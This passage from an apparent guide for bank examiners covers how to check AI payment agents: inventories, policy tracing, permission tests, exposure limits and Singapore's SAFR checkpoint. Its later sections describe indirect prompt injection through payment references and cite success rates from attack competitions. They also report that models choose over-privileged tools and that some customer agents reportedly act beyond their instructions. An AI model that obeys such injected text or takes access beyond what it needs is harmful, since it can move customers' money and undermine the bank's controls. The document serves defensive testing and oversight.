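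In RiskTemplate's timetable, the contract review alone lasts into the fourth week. An examiner with only four weeks on site cannot repeat the whole search, but can read the bank's results and repeat the search for one department. Payments would be a good choice, since an unlisted agent there could do the most damage.

### Agents that nobody bought

A bank can acquire an agent through an update to software it already uses. Fulcrum Digital's *The AI inventory reckoning is coming*, a vendor's article, gives the example of a workflow tool, approved years ago, that may now use AI to route work or score risks. The staff see an improved product, and the payment list doesn't show the change because the bank pays the same vendor as before. The bank's change records and the vendor's release notes are more useful. SBS CyberSecurity's *AI Governance Readiness Checklist* asks financial institutions whether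 they have a process for updating the inventory as vendors add AI. An examiner can test that process by picking three recent updates to major platforms and asking who checked them for new AI functions.

Employees can build agents too. Someone in the complaints team might connect an AI model to their email and the customer database, using their own password. The agent would then have all of that employee's permissions, and the bank's logs would record its actions as the employee's. Hundreds of replies sent at three in the morning or an expense claim for an AI subscription would be clues. The opinion article in American Banker raises the question of whether inventories include browser extensions, personal accounts on company devices and consumer tools outside the corporate network. If an employee copies customer data by hand into a tool on their own phone, the bank's systems may hold no record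 of the tool, and an examiner may have to rely on what staff say.

Agents can also start other agents. The payments agent might start a temporary helper that reads a long customer file and exists for only a few seconds. Roval AI warns that authorisation can pass down such a chain from one agent to the next, and that the resulting breaches may not be visible to any single control owner. The payments agent could start 100,000 helpers in a quarter, so a separate entry for each would be useless. Its own entry could instead state which kinds of helper it may start and which permissions it may pass on. An examiner could then pick a helper from the action log, trace it back to the payments agent, and check that the entry allows it. This check is possible only if the log records which agent started which.

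### Estimating how many agents are still missing

Even a careful search will miss some agents. An examiner can estimate how many by comparing two lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose the invented bank's inventory lists 40 agents, and its access logs, which record the programs that connected to AI models, show 30. Both lists include 24 of the same agents.

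The logs provide a sample of 30 of the bank's agents, and the inventory lists 24 of them, or 80%. If the inventory lists the same share of all the bank's agents, then its 40 agents are 80% of the total, which is 50. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap: 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

| | In the logs | Not in the logs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the inventory | 24 | 16 | 40 |
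| Not in the inventory | 6 | about 4 | about 10 |
| Total | 30 | about 20 | about 50 |

The examiner has seen 46 different agents, including six that are missing from the inventory. The estimated total of 50 includes four more that nobody has found. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 46 to about 55.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an agent's presence in the logs makes it neither more nor less likely to be in the inventory. This is often false. If the bank used the logs to compile its inventory, the same agents will tend to appear on both, and the estimate will be too low. Suppose the bank had noticed three of the six missing agents in its logs shortly before the examination and added them to the inventory. The inventory would have 43 entries and the overlap would be 27, so the estimate would fall to about 48, even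 though the bank would be running as many agents as before. If the bank had added all six, the estimate would be 46, which implies that no agents are missing.

Some agents may also be hard to find by any method. The bank could have another 20 agents on employees' own devices, which neither list covers. The figures would still be 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 70. The estimate is therefore best treated as a rough minimum when both lists tend to miss the same kinds of agents.

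Other errors push the estimate up. If the inventory covers mostly purchased agents and the logs cover mostly agents that staff built, the overlap will be small and the estimated total too high. The same happens if the examiner fails to match an agent that has different names on the two lists. Entries for agents that no longer run also inflate the total. If five of the 16 agents that appear only in the inventory have been out of use since before the logs began, the estimate should be 35 × 30 / 24, or about 44. An examiner should therefore test the inventory's accuracy before making the estimate, and choose a second list that the bank did not use to build its inventory. If the bank built its inventory from its logs, a list of payments to vendors might work as the second list.

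A generalist can do this arithmetic in a minute, and a small overlap is a reason to keep searching. But the result is weak support for a formal finding because it cannot identify any of the missing agents. The six agents the examiner has found are stronger evidence, especially if one of them can release payments without a working limit.

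## What governance documents and interviews can prove

Once an examiner knows which agents a bank runs, they usually read what the bank has written about those agents and interview the people in charge. For the payments agent, the file might contain a policy, an approval memo, minutes of the board's risk committee and the vendor's contract. An examiner can learn a lot from these about the people who run the agent, but much less about how it behaves.

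### What the file establishes

| Document | What it establishes well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Who answers for the agent's errors | Whether that person knows how the agent works |
| Approval memo | What the bank approved, when, and on what conditions | Whether the bank still runs the system it approved |
| Board papers and minutes | What managers told the directors, and when | Whether it was true |
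| Vendor contract | Whether the vendor may replace the model, and how much notice it owes | Whether the vendor gave notice |

A generalist can find faults in an afternoon by comparing documents. If the approval memo covers releases up to $5,000 and the inventory gives a limit of $10,000, someone may have raised the limit without approval. If the risk assessment was written two weeks after the agent launched, it cannot have influenced the decision to launch.

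Documents are weaker evidence about an agent than about a human clerk. A clerk who has read the policy knows that ignoring it could get them fired, so it has some effect even if nobody enforces it. The policy affects an agent only through what engineers put into the model's instructions, the permission layer and the other software, so rewriting the policy alone doesn't change what the agent does.

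### Tracing one sentence of policy

An examiner can find out whether a policy has had any effect by tracing a single sentence of it through the bank's systems. Financial auditors do something similar in a walkthrough, when they follow one transaction from start to finish. The trace has four steps:

1. Pick one sentence of policy that would matter if it were false.
2. Find the control that should carry it out.
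3. Find the record that the control ran.
4. Find a case in which the control should have changed the outcome, and see whether it did.

Suppose the payments bank's policy contains the sentence "The agent escalates every held payment where the customer shows signs of vulnerability" and lists three signs: confusion, recent bereavement and pressure from another person.

For the second step, the examiner asks an engineer to show the instructions that the running system sends to the model. They are in plain English, so a generalist can read them. They mention confusion and bereavement but not pressure from another person, because the bank added that sign to the policy in the spring and nobody updated the instructions. The control therefore has a design fault, although the model might still escalate cases of pressure without being told to.

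In the third step, the examiner checks whether the control operated. The action log contains 260 escalations for vulnerability during the quarter, so it did. But there were 25 a week for the first eight weeks and only 12 a week for the last five. Fewer vulnerable customers may have had payments held, or somebody may have changed the system, so the examiner asks for the change records from the ninth week.

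The case for the fourth step should come from outside the agent's own escalations, such as from fraud claims, complaints or branch notes, because the agent has already recognised the customers it escalated. The bank's fraud team supplies a list of customers who reported a scam during the quarter. One of them lost $3,900 in a payment the agent released. The day before, her son had called the bank, worried about a stranger on the phone, and an employee had added a note to her account. Nothing in the log shows that the model received the note.

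That one case shows that the word "every" in the policy is wrong. The examiner would need a sample to find out how often the agent misses vulnerable customers. If the agent had escalated the payment, the examiner would have learned only that the sentence was true of one customer.

The fourth step is the easiest to leave out because a bank can produce plenty of evidence for the third. A control can run every day and leave a complete record without changing anything.

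### Asking three people the same question

Interviews can mislead in a similar way, because a manager asked about the agent may describe the policy instead. One remedy is to ask the same question separately of the business owner who answers for the agent, the engineer who maintains it, and a human reviewer who receives its escalated cases. The question should describe a particular situation. For example, the examiner could ask what happens next if a man calls the bank because a stranger has told his mother to send money, and an hour later the filter holds her payment of $3,900.

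The owner answers that a person always looks at such a payment. The engineer says the model should escalate the case if it receives the note about the call, but the account-history tool includes staff notes only for payments above $5,000. The reviewer gets bereavement cases most days and can't remember one involving a stranger on the phone.

All three may be honest, but the owner believes in a safeguard that doesn't exist for payments of $5,000 or less. The disagreement is a finding because the person responsible for the agent does not know how it works. It also explains why the model never received the note in the traced case.

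Agreement among the system's owner, engineer and reviewer is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all three might have attended the same briefing. It helps to ask each of them how they know. The owner may be relying on the written policy, the engineer on the software itself, and the reviewer on what appears in the queue. Interviewing them on the same day gives them less time to compare answers.

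The examiner can then ask the engineer to run the case in a test copy of the system. The examiner should supply the details, because a bank that chooses its own demonstration will choose one that works. A payment of $3,900 and one of $5,100, with the same note on the account, would show whether the engineer is right about the threshold. One run of each is probably enough to check the threshold, because ordinary software applies it, but not to check whether the model reliably escalates the larger payment.

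### Six questions with weak and strong answers

The answers in this table are invented.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop a release of $12,000? | "The agent's instructions forbid it." | "The permission layer would reject it. Here is the setting, and here is a request it rejected in August." |
| How does the agent find out that a customer is vulnerable? | "The model is very good at spotting vulnerability." | "It reads the payment message, and staff notes if the payment is above $5,000. It misses anything that is only in a call recording." |
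| What did your monitoring last cause you to change? | "We monitor the agent continuously on a dashboard." | "Escalations for vulnerability halved in one week, so we sent all payments to new payees to reviewers until we found the cause. Here is the ticket." |
| Who outside the team has challenged the agent's design, and what changed? | "The risk department reviewed and approved it." | "The risk department refused our proposed limit of $25,000 and we settled on $10,000. Here is its memo." |
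| What did the vendor last change, and how did you find out? | "The vendor tells us about all material changes." | "It replaced the model on October 12. It had told us ten days earlier, and two of our test cases failed on the new version." |
| Who could suspend the agent tonight? | "The AI governance committee has that authority." | "The duty manager, whose name is on this rota. She last did it in July, and it took four minutes." |

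A bank with no working controls could give most of the weak answers truthfully. The strong answers are harder to give without the control, because they include an event, a date or a setting that the examiner can check. Until someone checks those details, the answers are unverified, and a well-prepared manager can learn to sound specific.

In two of the strong answers, staff also admit a weakness. The engineer volunteers that the agent misses information found only in call recordings, and someone reports that two test cases failed. If an examiner criticizes staff for every such admission, they will make fewer of them at the next examination.

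### JPMorgan's losses in 2012

Examiners had plenty of documents and interviews to draw on before JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" trading losses in 2012. That year, the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The OCC had 65 examiners on site at the bank. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs what they knew, partly from the OCC's confidential review of its own work.

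Between January and April 2012, the office exceeded its risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times. The bank disclosed the breaches to the OCC in routine reports as they happened. The Subcommittee found no evidence that examiners read those reports when they arrived, analysed the breaches or asked which trades had caused them. The bank also told the OCC about a new model that cut the office's measured risk by about half overnight, and the OCC did not ask how. In its own review, the OCC concluded that it had failed to monitor and investigate the breaches.

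One more question in a trace could have exposed the problem. The bank's policy was that a business should reduce its positions after breaching a limit. The limits were the control, and the breach reports showed that the bank was measuring risk against them. An examiner could have picked any breach and asked what the traders had sold as a result. Often the answer would have been nothing, because managers largely ignored the breaches or raised the limits. After the losses, the bank promised the OCC that its businesses would promptly reduce their exposure after a breach, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations pointed out was already the bank's policy.

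An interview also misled the examiners. In late January 2012, the office's chief financial officer, John Wilmot, told them that the risk-weighted assets of its trading book would fall from $70 billion to $40 billion. Banks use this total, in which riskier holdings count for more, to work out how much capital they need. The examiners took him to mean that the book itself would shrink. Instead, the derivatives portfolio that made up most of it grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value within the quarter. Wilmot later told the Subcommittee that he had meant only the risk-weighted figure and had not known how the traders planned to reduce it. If the examiners had asked him what the portfolio's face value would be at the end of March, they would have had an answer they could check. The traders could also have told the examiners that the plan was to buy more derivatives.

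In March, the OCC received an internal audit report that described a plan to expand the derivatives book. An examiner dismissed the report because it was already out of date and Wilmot had told him something different. The portfolio's current size would have shown which account was right, but the examiner accepted Wilmot's statement without looking for a record of it.

Some missing documents were informative. The OCC had not received the office's valuation reports for February and March, but noticed only after the press exposed the trades on April 6. It asked for the reports on April 13, and the bank sent them that day. The bank later discovered that traders had been hiding losses in those months by overvaluing their positions. A generalist can catch a gap like this by checking the reports received against a list of those the bank should send.

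Agents make some of these mistakes easier to repeat. The payments agent's permission layer might log hundreds of rejected requests a month, and the bank might accurately report the total. An examiner who only files the report has proof that the permission layer blocks requests on some routes, but still doesn't know why the agent keeps requesting more than $10,000.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

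New York City's Local Law 144 relies even more on documents. Employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave many details to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect, so two similar summaries may reflect very different amounts of work.

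DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city agency's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". The agency had found one problem when it reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The agency did not use its formal enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office for these reviews, though it could have done both.

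*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Timko and Schmidt's firm helps employers with such audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The agency denied that there was evidence of widespread violations and declined to investigate all 17, so some may be harmless.

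Documents can still be useful evidence when reviewers read them closely. Both teams reviewed the same published audits, and the Comptroller's auditors found more because they examined them more carefully. A bank examiner could do the same with the payments agent's file by asking, for example, whether the person who signed the independent review also helped to build the agent. Neither count measures whether any of the hiring tools discriminated, because a summary can be flawless or careless whether or not the tool is biased.

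The city agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The Comptroller's auditors also called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. If the payments bank reports that no customer has complained about its agent, an examiner can ask the bank to submit a test complaint and track where it goes.

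In its reply, the agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and reviews of system documentation, but not to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Its reliance on complaints may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a proactive approach, a larger budget and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division. More staff would help, because the agency said it waited for complaints due to a lack of resources.

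### The case for and against reading documents

Defenders of document review can argue that it takes less time than tracing policies through a system, though critics object that it rewards good writing and can reassure an examiner about a system that nobody has tried. Suppose that reading one agent's file takes half a day and tracing one sentence of policy takes two days. For a bank with 40 agents, the examiner would need 20 days to read every file and 80 days to trace one sentence for each agent. An inspection team with a few weeks on site can read all the files but will have to choose what to trace, and it can use the files to choose well.

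The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, though harshly critical of the OCC, also described timely information about breached risk limits as a "valuable, cost-effective tool" for regulators. But the breach reports came from the bank's measurements of its positions, so the praise applies more to records than to policies. The reports didn't help in 2012 because nobody seems to have read them.

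The second defence is that documents create accountability. The policy on vulnerable customers names an owner and sets a standard, so the release of the $3,900 is an error that a particular manager has to explain. Without the policy, the payments bank could call the release a reasonable judgement that turned out badly.

The JPMorgan case supports this defence. In December 2010, more than a year before the large losses, the OCC issued a formal finding that the investment office had to document its investment policies and portfolio decisions. The office's head objected for 45 minutes. In her written reply, she promised better documentation for one portfolio but left out the one that contained the derivatives, and the OCC did not notice. The OCC should have checked the bank's progress by December 2011 but postponed the check until the autumn of 2012, which was too late. Better documentation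 might not have stopped the traders, but the poor documentation was an early sign of trouble, and following it up would have led examiners to the portfolio.

The case is therefore a counterexample to the OCC and FDIC's 2026 argument that nobody had demonstrated a link between weak policies and later financial trouble, though one bank cannot show how common the link is. Despite this case, an examiner who found the same weakness today might be able to offer only an observation. The OCC has kept some room to treat banks like JPMorgan more strictly. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the agency may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices it would treat more leniently at a community bank.

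The third defence is that a bank can be punished for lying in its documents. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a federal crime. This probably deters many outright lies, but it has less effect on the policies that make up an agent's file, because a policy describes what the agent should do. If the agent then fails to escalate a vulnerable customer, the bank has broken its own rule but has not made a false statement.

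People can also be wrong in good faith. In May 2012, an OCC examiner asked JPMorgan's chief risk officer when he had realised that the derivatives were overvalued, and he replied that they were not. Two months later, the bank restated its results, adding $660 million of losses. The Subcommittee accepted that he might have been sincere. One examiner believed that the bank had "lied to" and "deceived" the agency by withholding what it knew, but the OCC concluded that the misleading profit figures were not a deliberate attempt to deceive it.

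An examiner can make better use of the threat of punishment by asking for a signed statement of fact instead of a policy. For example, the head of payment operations could confirm in writing that, between July 1 and September 30, the agent escalated every held payment where staff had noted pressure from another person, and describe how the bank checked. A manager who wasn't sure would have to investigate before signing, and if the manager refused to sign, the examiner would know where to look.

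These are good reasons to read an agent's whole file first. They only partly answer the critics, because someone can sign a statement in good faith and still be wrong. The payments bank might have searched its staff notes for the word "pressure" and missed the note about a stranger on the phone. The examiner would have to ask for the search terms and read some of the notes the search did not find.

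## Checking what the agent is able to do

Tool permissions are the easiest of the three properties to check, because ordinary software enforces them outside the model. An examiner can have someone read the settings and then try to bypass them. A single refusal by the permission layer is also stronger evidence than a single refusal by the model, because the model may respond differently next time.

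*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the strongest case for permissions, arguing that an agent cannot misuse a credential, such as a password or digital key, that does not exist in its system, however well it reasons or evades controls. If so, the protection should hold as models become more capable. But it depends on the agent having no other way to get the credential, such as from a file where an employee once saved a password.

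### Three places to put a limit

The payments bank could put its $10,000 limit in the model's instructions, the permission layer, or the payment system.

| Where the limit is | What could get past it | How an examiner can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A mistake by the model, or text that misdirects it | Many runs, which can never rule out a failure |
| Permission layer | A route to the payment system that avoids the layer | One attempt on each known route, and a search for others |
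| Payment system | A different account with a higher limit | One attempt with each account the agent can use |

The payment system is the safest place for the limit, because every payment has to go through it. A bank can also put the limit in the instructions, so that the model wastes less time on requests that will fail.

An agent may use a permission it doesn't need, though banks sometimes defend such permissions by saying that the agent never uses them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough, and did so more often after a temporary failure. If the payments agent's account-history tool timed out, for example, the model might switch to an administrator's tool that can both read and edit the same history.

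Unneeded permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub had more permissions than they needed. In a vendor's analysis of cloud systems, people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. Both figures suggest that an examiner who looks for unneeded permissions will usually find some, though neither describes banks' agents.

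### Trying forbidden actions

The examination has four steps. The bank's own staff do the hands-on work, so the examiner never needs a login.

| Step | What the bank's staff do | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export | Export the permissions of every account the agent can use | A generalist can direct this, but a specialist should read the configuration |
| 2. Compare | Explain each difference between the export and the approved list | A generalist, once somebody has put the export into plain English |
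| 3. Attempt | Try forbidden actions in a test environment | A generalist |
| 4. Confirm | Show that each attempt failed and that the log recorded it | A generalist |

The export should come directly from the systems that enforce the permissions, while the examiner watches. A spreadsheet prepared by hand for the examination doesn't prove what the permissions are. A generalist with a background in information technology can often read an account's access rights. A specialist is most useful for examining the software that selects which tools to offer the model at each step, which is harder to follow because one rule may override another.

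In the third step, staff should use the agent's credentials to send the forbidden request without going through the model. If they instead asked the agent to release $12,000 and it declined, the request might never have reached the permission layer.

Staff can start with a request that should succeed, such as a release of $9,000. If it fails, the test environment may be broken, and later refusals would not show that the $10,000 limit works. Staff can then try $10,001, and £10,000, which is over the limit when converted to dollars. The examiner should check the test ledger as well as the error message, because a badly written tool can report an error after it has sent the money.

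The test environment must also have the same settings as the live system. Staff can export both sets of settings and run a program that lists the differences. Without this comparison, a bank could pass every test on a correctly configured copy while the live agent had no limit.

A bank can limit more than amounts. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have no more access than its work requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which this principle should hold. The table applies them to the payments agent.

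| Level | A limit on the payments agent | A forbidden action to try |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools it can see | It has no tool for refunds | Call the refund tool |
| When it may use a tool | It may release a payment only after the sanctions result arrives | Release a payment with no sanctions result |
| What it may put in a request | It may not release more than $10,000 or change the payee | Release $10,001, or replace the payee's account number |
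| What data it gets back | It sees only the history of the customer whose payment is on hold | Fetch another customer's history |
| What it may pass on | A helper that it starts may read files but not release payments | Release $100 with the helper's credentials |

A generalist can think of most of these attempts because they require knowledge of payments, not AI. The export in the first step is still essential because it can show routes nobody thought to try.

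### When the approved list is itself too generous

If the agent's permissions match the approved list, the examiner knows that the bank built what it approved. The approved list may still allow too much, and there may be no single correct list to compare it with.

Suppose the payments agent needs to read the payment history of a customer whose payment is on hold. The bank's system offers two permissions. One covers every customer's payments, and the other covers all records, including medical notes, of customers with a held payment. Either is enough for the job, but each allows access that the other doesn't.

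*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) used the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their own services to measure how often a task has more than one minimal set of permissions. The share was about 30 to 33% on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace software, and 3.2% for Google. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions. An examiner can ask for the approval memo and look for the option that the bank rejected. If the memo mentions only one option, the engineers probably made the choice, and the person who signed may not have known there was a choice to make.

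Some newer systems grant permissions for one task at a time. For the $4,200 payment, the bank's software could give the agent the right to release only that payment, and withdraw it when the case closes. This is safer than a standing permission but harder to examine, because a single export would show only the rights that existed at that moment. A specialist would have to read the rule that grants them. *Authorization Architectures* warns that a manipulated request can obtain a broader permission than the task needs, so the rule should take the amount and payee from the payment record and ignore anything the model has written.

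### Four ways that a clean export can mislead

**Shared and inherited credentials.** The payments agent's account might belong to a group called "payment operations", to which the bank gave refund rights last year. A list of permissions granted directly to the agent would not include refunds. The examiner should ask for effective permissions, which include everything an account gets from its groups and roles. Sharing an account can also let payments bypass a limit. If the $10,000 limit is in the permission layer and an older program uses the same account to reach the payment system directly, the limit does not apply to that program, and the agent could avoid the limit if it could run the program.

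**Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together.** Suppose a customer-service agent may mark a payee as trusted, and the payments agent usually releases payments to trusted payees. A fraudster who persuades the first agent to mark an account as trusted may then be able to get money out through the second. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one by one may not reveal such chains.

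Parisel addresses this by mapping the agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if their actions reach far enough across the organisation and either the first can write something that the second reads or the two can communicate. The distance between two systems is 2^−(2D+1) multiplied by a sensitivity factor of 1 to 2, where D is the level in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both. Two systems with only the whole bank in common (D = 0) are between 0.5 and 1 apart, and two in the same department (D = 1) are between 0.125 and 0.25 apart.

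A bank that kept only arrows scoring 0.5 or more would keep the one from customer service to payments but drop any chain entirely inside the payments department, even though such a chain could cost the bank just as much. Parisel says the score does not measure severity and an arrow shows possible influence, not an actual event. The bank chooses the threshold, so an examiner should ask what a lower threshold would add. A generalist without such a map can list everything the payments agent reads and ask who or what can change each item.

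**Tools added while the agent runs.** Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other programs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a count of tens of thousands of servers that offer tools this way. If the payments agent can use whatever a server offers, the server's owner could add a tool after the export. The permission layer should hold a fixed list of allowed tools and refuse all others. Staff can test this by adding a harmless dummy tool to a test server and trying to call it.

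The protocol also lets a server attach hints about what a tool does, such as whether it changes anything. A "read-only" hint is a statement by whoever wrote the tool, so staff should test it by trying to change something with the tool.

**Delegation.** A helper that the payments agent starts should get less access than the agent has. Two faults are easy to miss. If the bank counts each helper's releases separately, ten helpers can release ten times the intended maximum. A read-only helper may also influence the agent's actions, because the agent reads its reply. For this reason, Parisel treats communication between agents as running both ways.

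### Hostile text within the permissions

An attacker may not need to make the agent exceed its permissions. For example, a fraudster could put instructions in a payment reference. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack through text that the agent reads while working. If the payments agent followed the instructions, it might release a fraudulent $4,200 payment. The permission layer would allow the payment because the agent is permitted to release that amount, and fixed rules on amounts don't check whether a decision is good.

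Two large public competitions measured how often such attacks work. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 of the attempts, or about 3.4%, caused policy violations. Attacks hidden in outside material worked better than direct requests. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, ten tries were enough to produce nearly every kind of violation in most of the models.

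Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested only hidden instructions. Their 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harmful actions were related to the work the agent was already doing, which makes the results especially relevant to permissions. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply to succeed. A bank employee who read only the payments agent's summaries could miss such an attack, but the tool calls in the action log would show the release.

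These rates are not forecasts for a bank. The participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. The models also date from 2025. When the researchers replayed successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But a fraudster can keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200).

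There is less evidence from outside competitions, and it is less alarming. Google searched a public archive of web pages for hidden instructions to AI systems and found that many of the matches were research papers and articles about the subject. The rest seemed to be mostly pranks and experiments, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But the scan covered only public web pages, and a fraudster targeting a bank would put the instructions in a payment reference or an email.

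Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem one solves and moves on from. To test for it, an examiner can ask the bank to put harmless instructions into payment references and see what the agent does. A generalist can direct this test, though a specialist will write more convincing attempts. Since no set of tests can be complete, the bank should also limit the damage a successful attack could do.

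### How much money the agent could release

Suppose the payment system accepts at most 400 releases an hour from the agent, each for up to $10,000. Without a cumulative limit, the agent could release $4 million an hour (400 × $10,000). The limit per payment would stop a single mistaken release of $200 million, but the agent could still release the same sum in 50 hours through 20,000 payments of $10,000.

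Suppose the bank adds a cap of $5 million per calendar day. The agent decides about 1,500 cases on a working day, so if the average payment is $2,000, the cap leaves room for a busy day. At full speed, the agent would reach the cap in 75 minutes.

| Time until somebody stops the agent | No cumulative limit | Cap of $5 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $4 million | $4 million |
| 8 hours on one day | $32 million | $5 million |
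| One full day | $96 million | $5 million |
| Friday 8 p.m. to Monday 8 a.m. | $240 million | $20 million |

The cap makes no difference in the first hour, but over a weekend it reduces the amount the agent could release from $240 million to $20 million. For a bank with $2 billion in capital, that is a reduction from 12% of capital to 1%. The weekend total is four times the cap because the 60 hours fall on four calendar days. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period instead would reduce the total to $15 million and prevent the agent from releasing $5 million just before midnight and another $5 million just after.

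These figures are upper limits, because most of the payments might be genuine and the bank might recover some of the others. The agent might also run out of payments to release. If it can release only payments that the filter has held, about 1,500 a day at $10,000 each would total about $15 million. That lower figure is safe to use only if the release tool rejects payments that the filter never held, which staff can test, and if nobody can flood the queue with payments, which a fraudster with many accounts might be able to do.

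A generalist can do the whole calculation once staff have confirmed the three limits by trying to exceed them. To test the daily cap, staff can lower it to $20,000 in the test environment and send three releases of $9,000, the third of which should fail. An examiner should also ask how often the cap stops legitimate payments. *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring wrongful refusals as well as prevented attacks, and a cap that delays customers' wages every month will soon be raised or removed.

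A possible loss of $240 million over one weekend, worked out from the bank's own settings, could support a formal finding, though the bank could still argue that the loss is unlikely.

### A checkpoint before every action

The payments bank's permission layer is a simple version of a design that the financial industry has begun to describe in more detail. On July 3, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, with financial institutions and technology companies, published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers agents that can act on their own, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

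SAFR puts a checkpoint between each of the agent's decisions and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its four parts, which would handle the $4,200 release as follows:

1. The agent submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The identity component checks that the request comes from a registered agent.
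2. The controls repository, the bank's rulebook, supplies the rules that apply, such as the $10,000 limit and the ban on releasing payments with a sanctions flag.
3. The disposition engine compares the request with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
4. The audit log records the decision. The bank can add entries but not change old ones without leaving a trace.

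This design would make an examiner's work easier. The rules are in one place, every refusal leaves an entry, and staff can test the checkpoint by sending it forbidden requests. But the engine assesses only actions that are "in scope", so the examiner has to ask which actions are out of scope and whether any route to the payment system avoids the checkpoint. The record also contains the agent's reasons. If hostile text has misdirected the agent, those reasons may be plausible but wrong, so a rule that relies on them is much weaker than one that checks the amount.

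According to the Monetary Authority of Singapore, industry members have applied SAFR to payments within predefined limits (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). This shows that firms can build such a checkpoint, but not how many bad actions it stops. Examiners cannot demand one, as Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate any such guidance or expectation. Examiners outside Singapore can use SAFR mainly as a list of parts to look for.

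### Agents that customers bring

Some AI agents that act inside a bank's systems are not the bank's own. A customer can give an agent their username and password, and it can then do whatever the customer can do online. Unnamed sources in Mills's *Scoop* (2026), an Axios story, said that major American banks had detected such agents in customers' accounts and that some of the agents seemed to act beyond their instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify those detections. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

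Several banks have restricted outside agents. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on October 13, 2026 that the bank would not let in just any external agent (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). Mills writes that most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, so that an agent can see a customer's accounts but not move money.

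The operational resilience part of the OCC's framework mentions external agents that interact through a bank's channels, according to Morrison Foerster. The four-step check only partly works for these agents, because the bank has no approved list for an agent it did not build and an export would show only the customer's own permissions. Mills's sources say many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed what an agent did in the account.

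Read-only access is easy to test. Staff open a test customer account, connect an outside agent through the read-only route and try to make a transfer, which should fail. They can then sign in with the customer's password through an automated program and see whether the bank detects the program. Even if it does, it may miss other programs that behave more like people.

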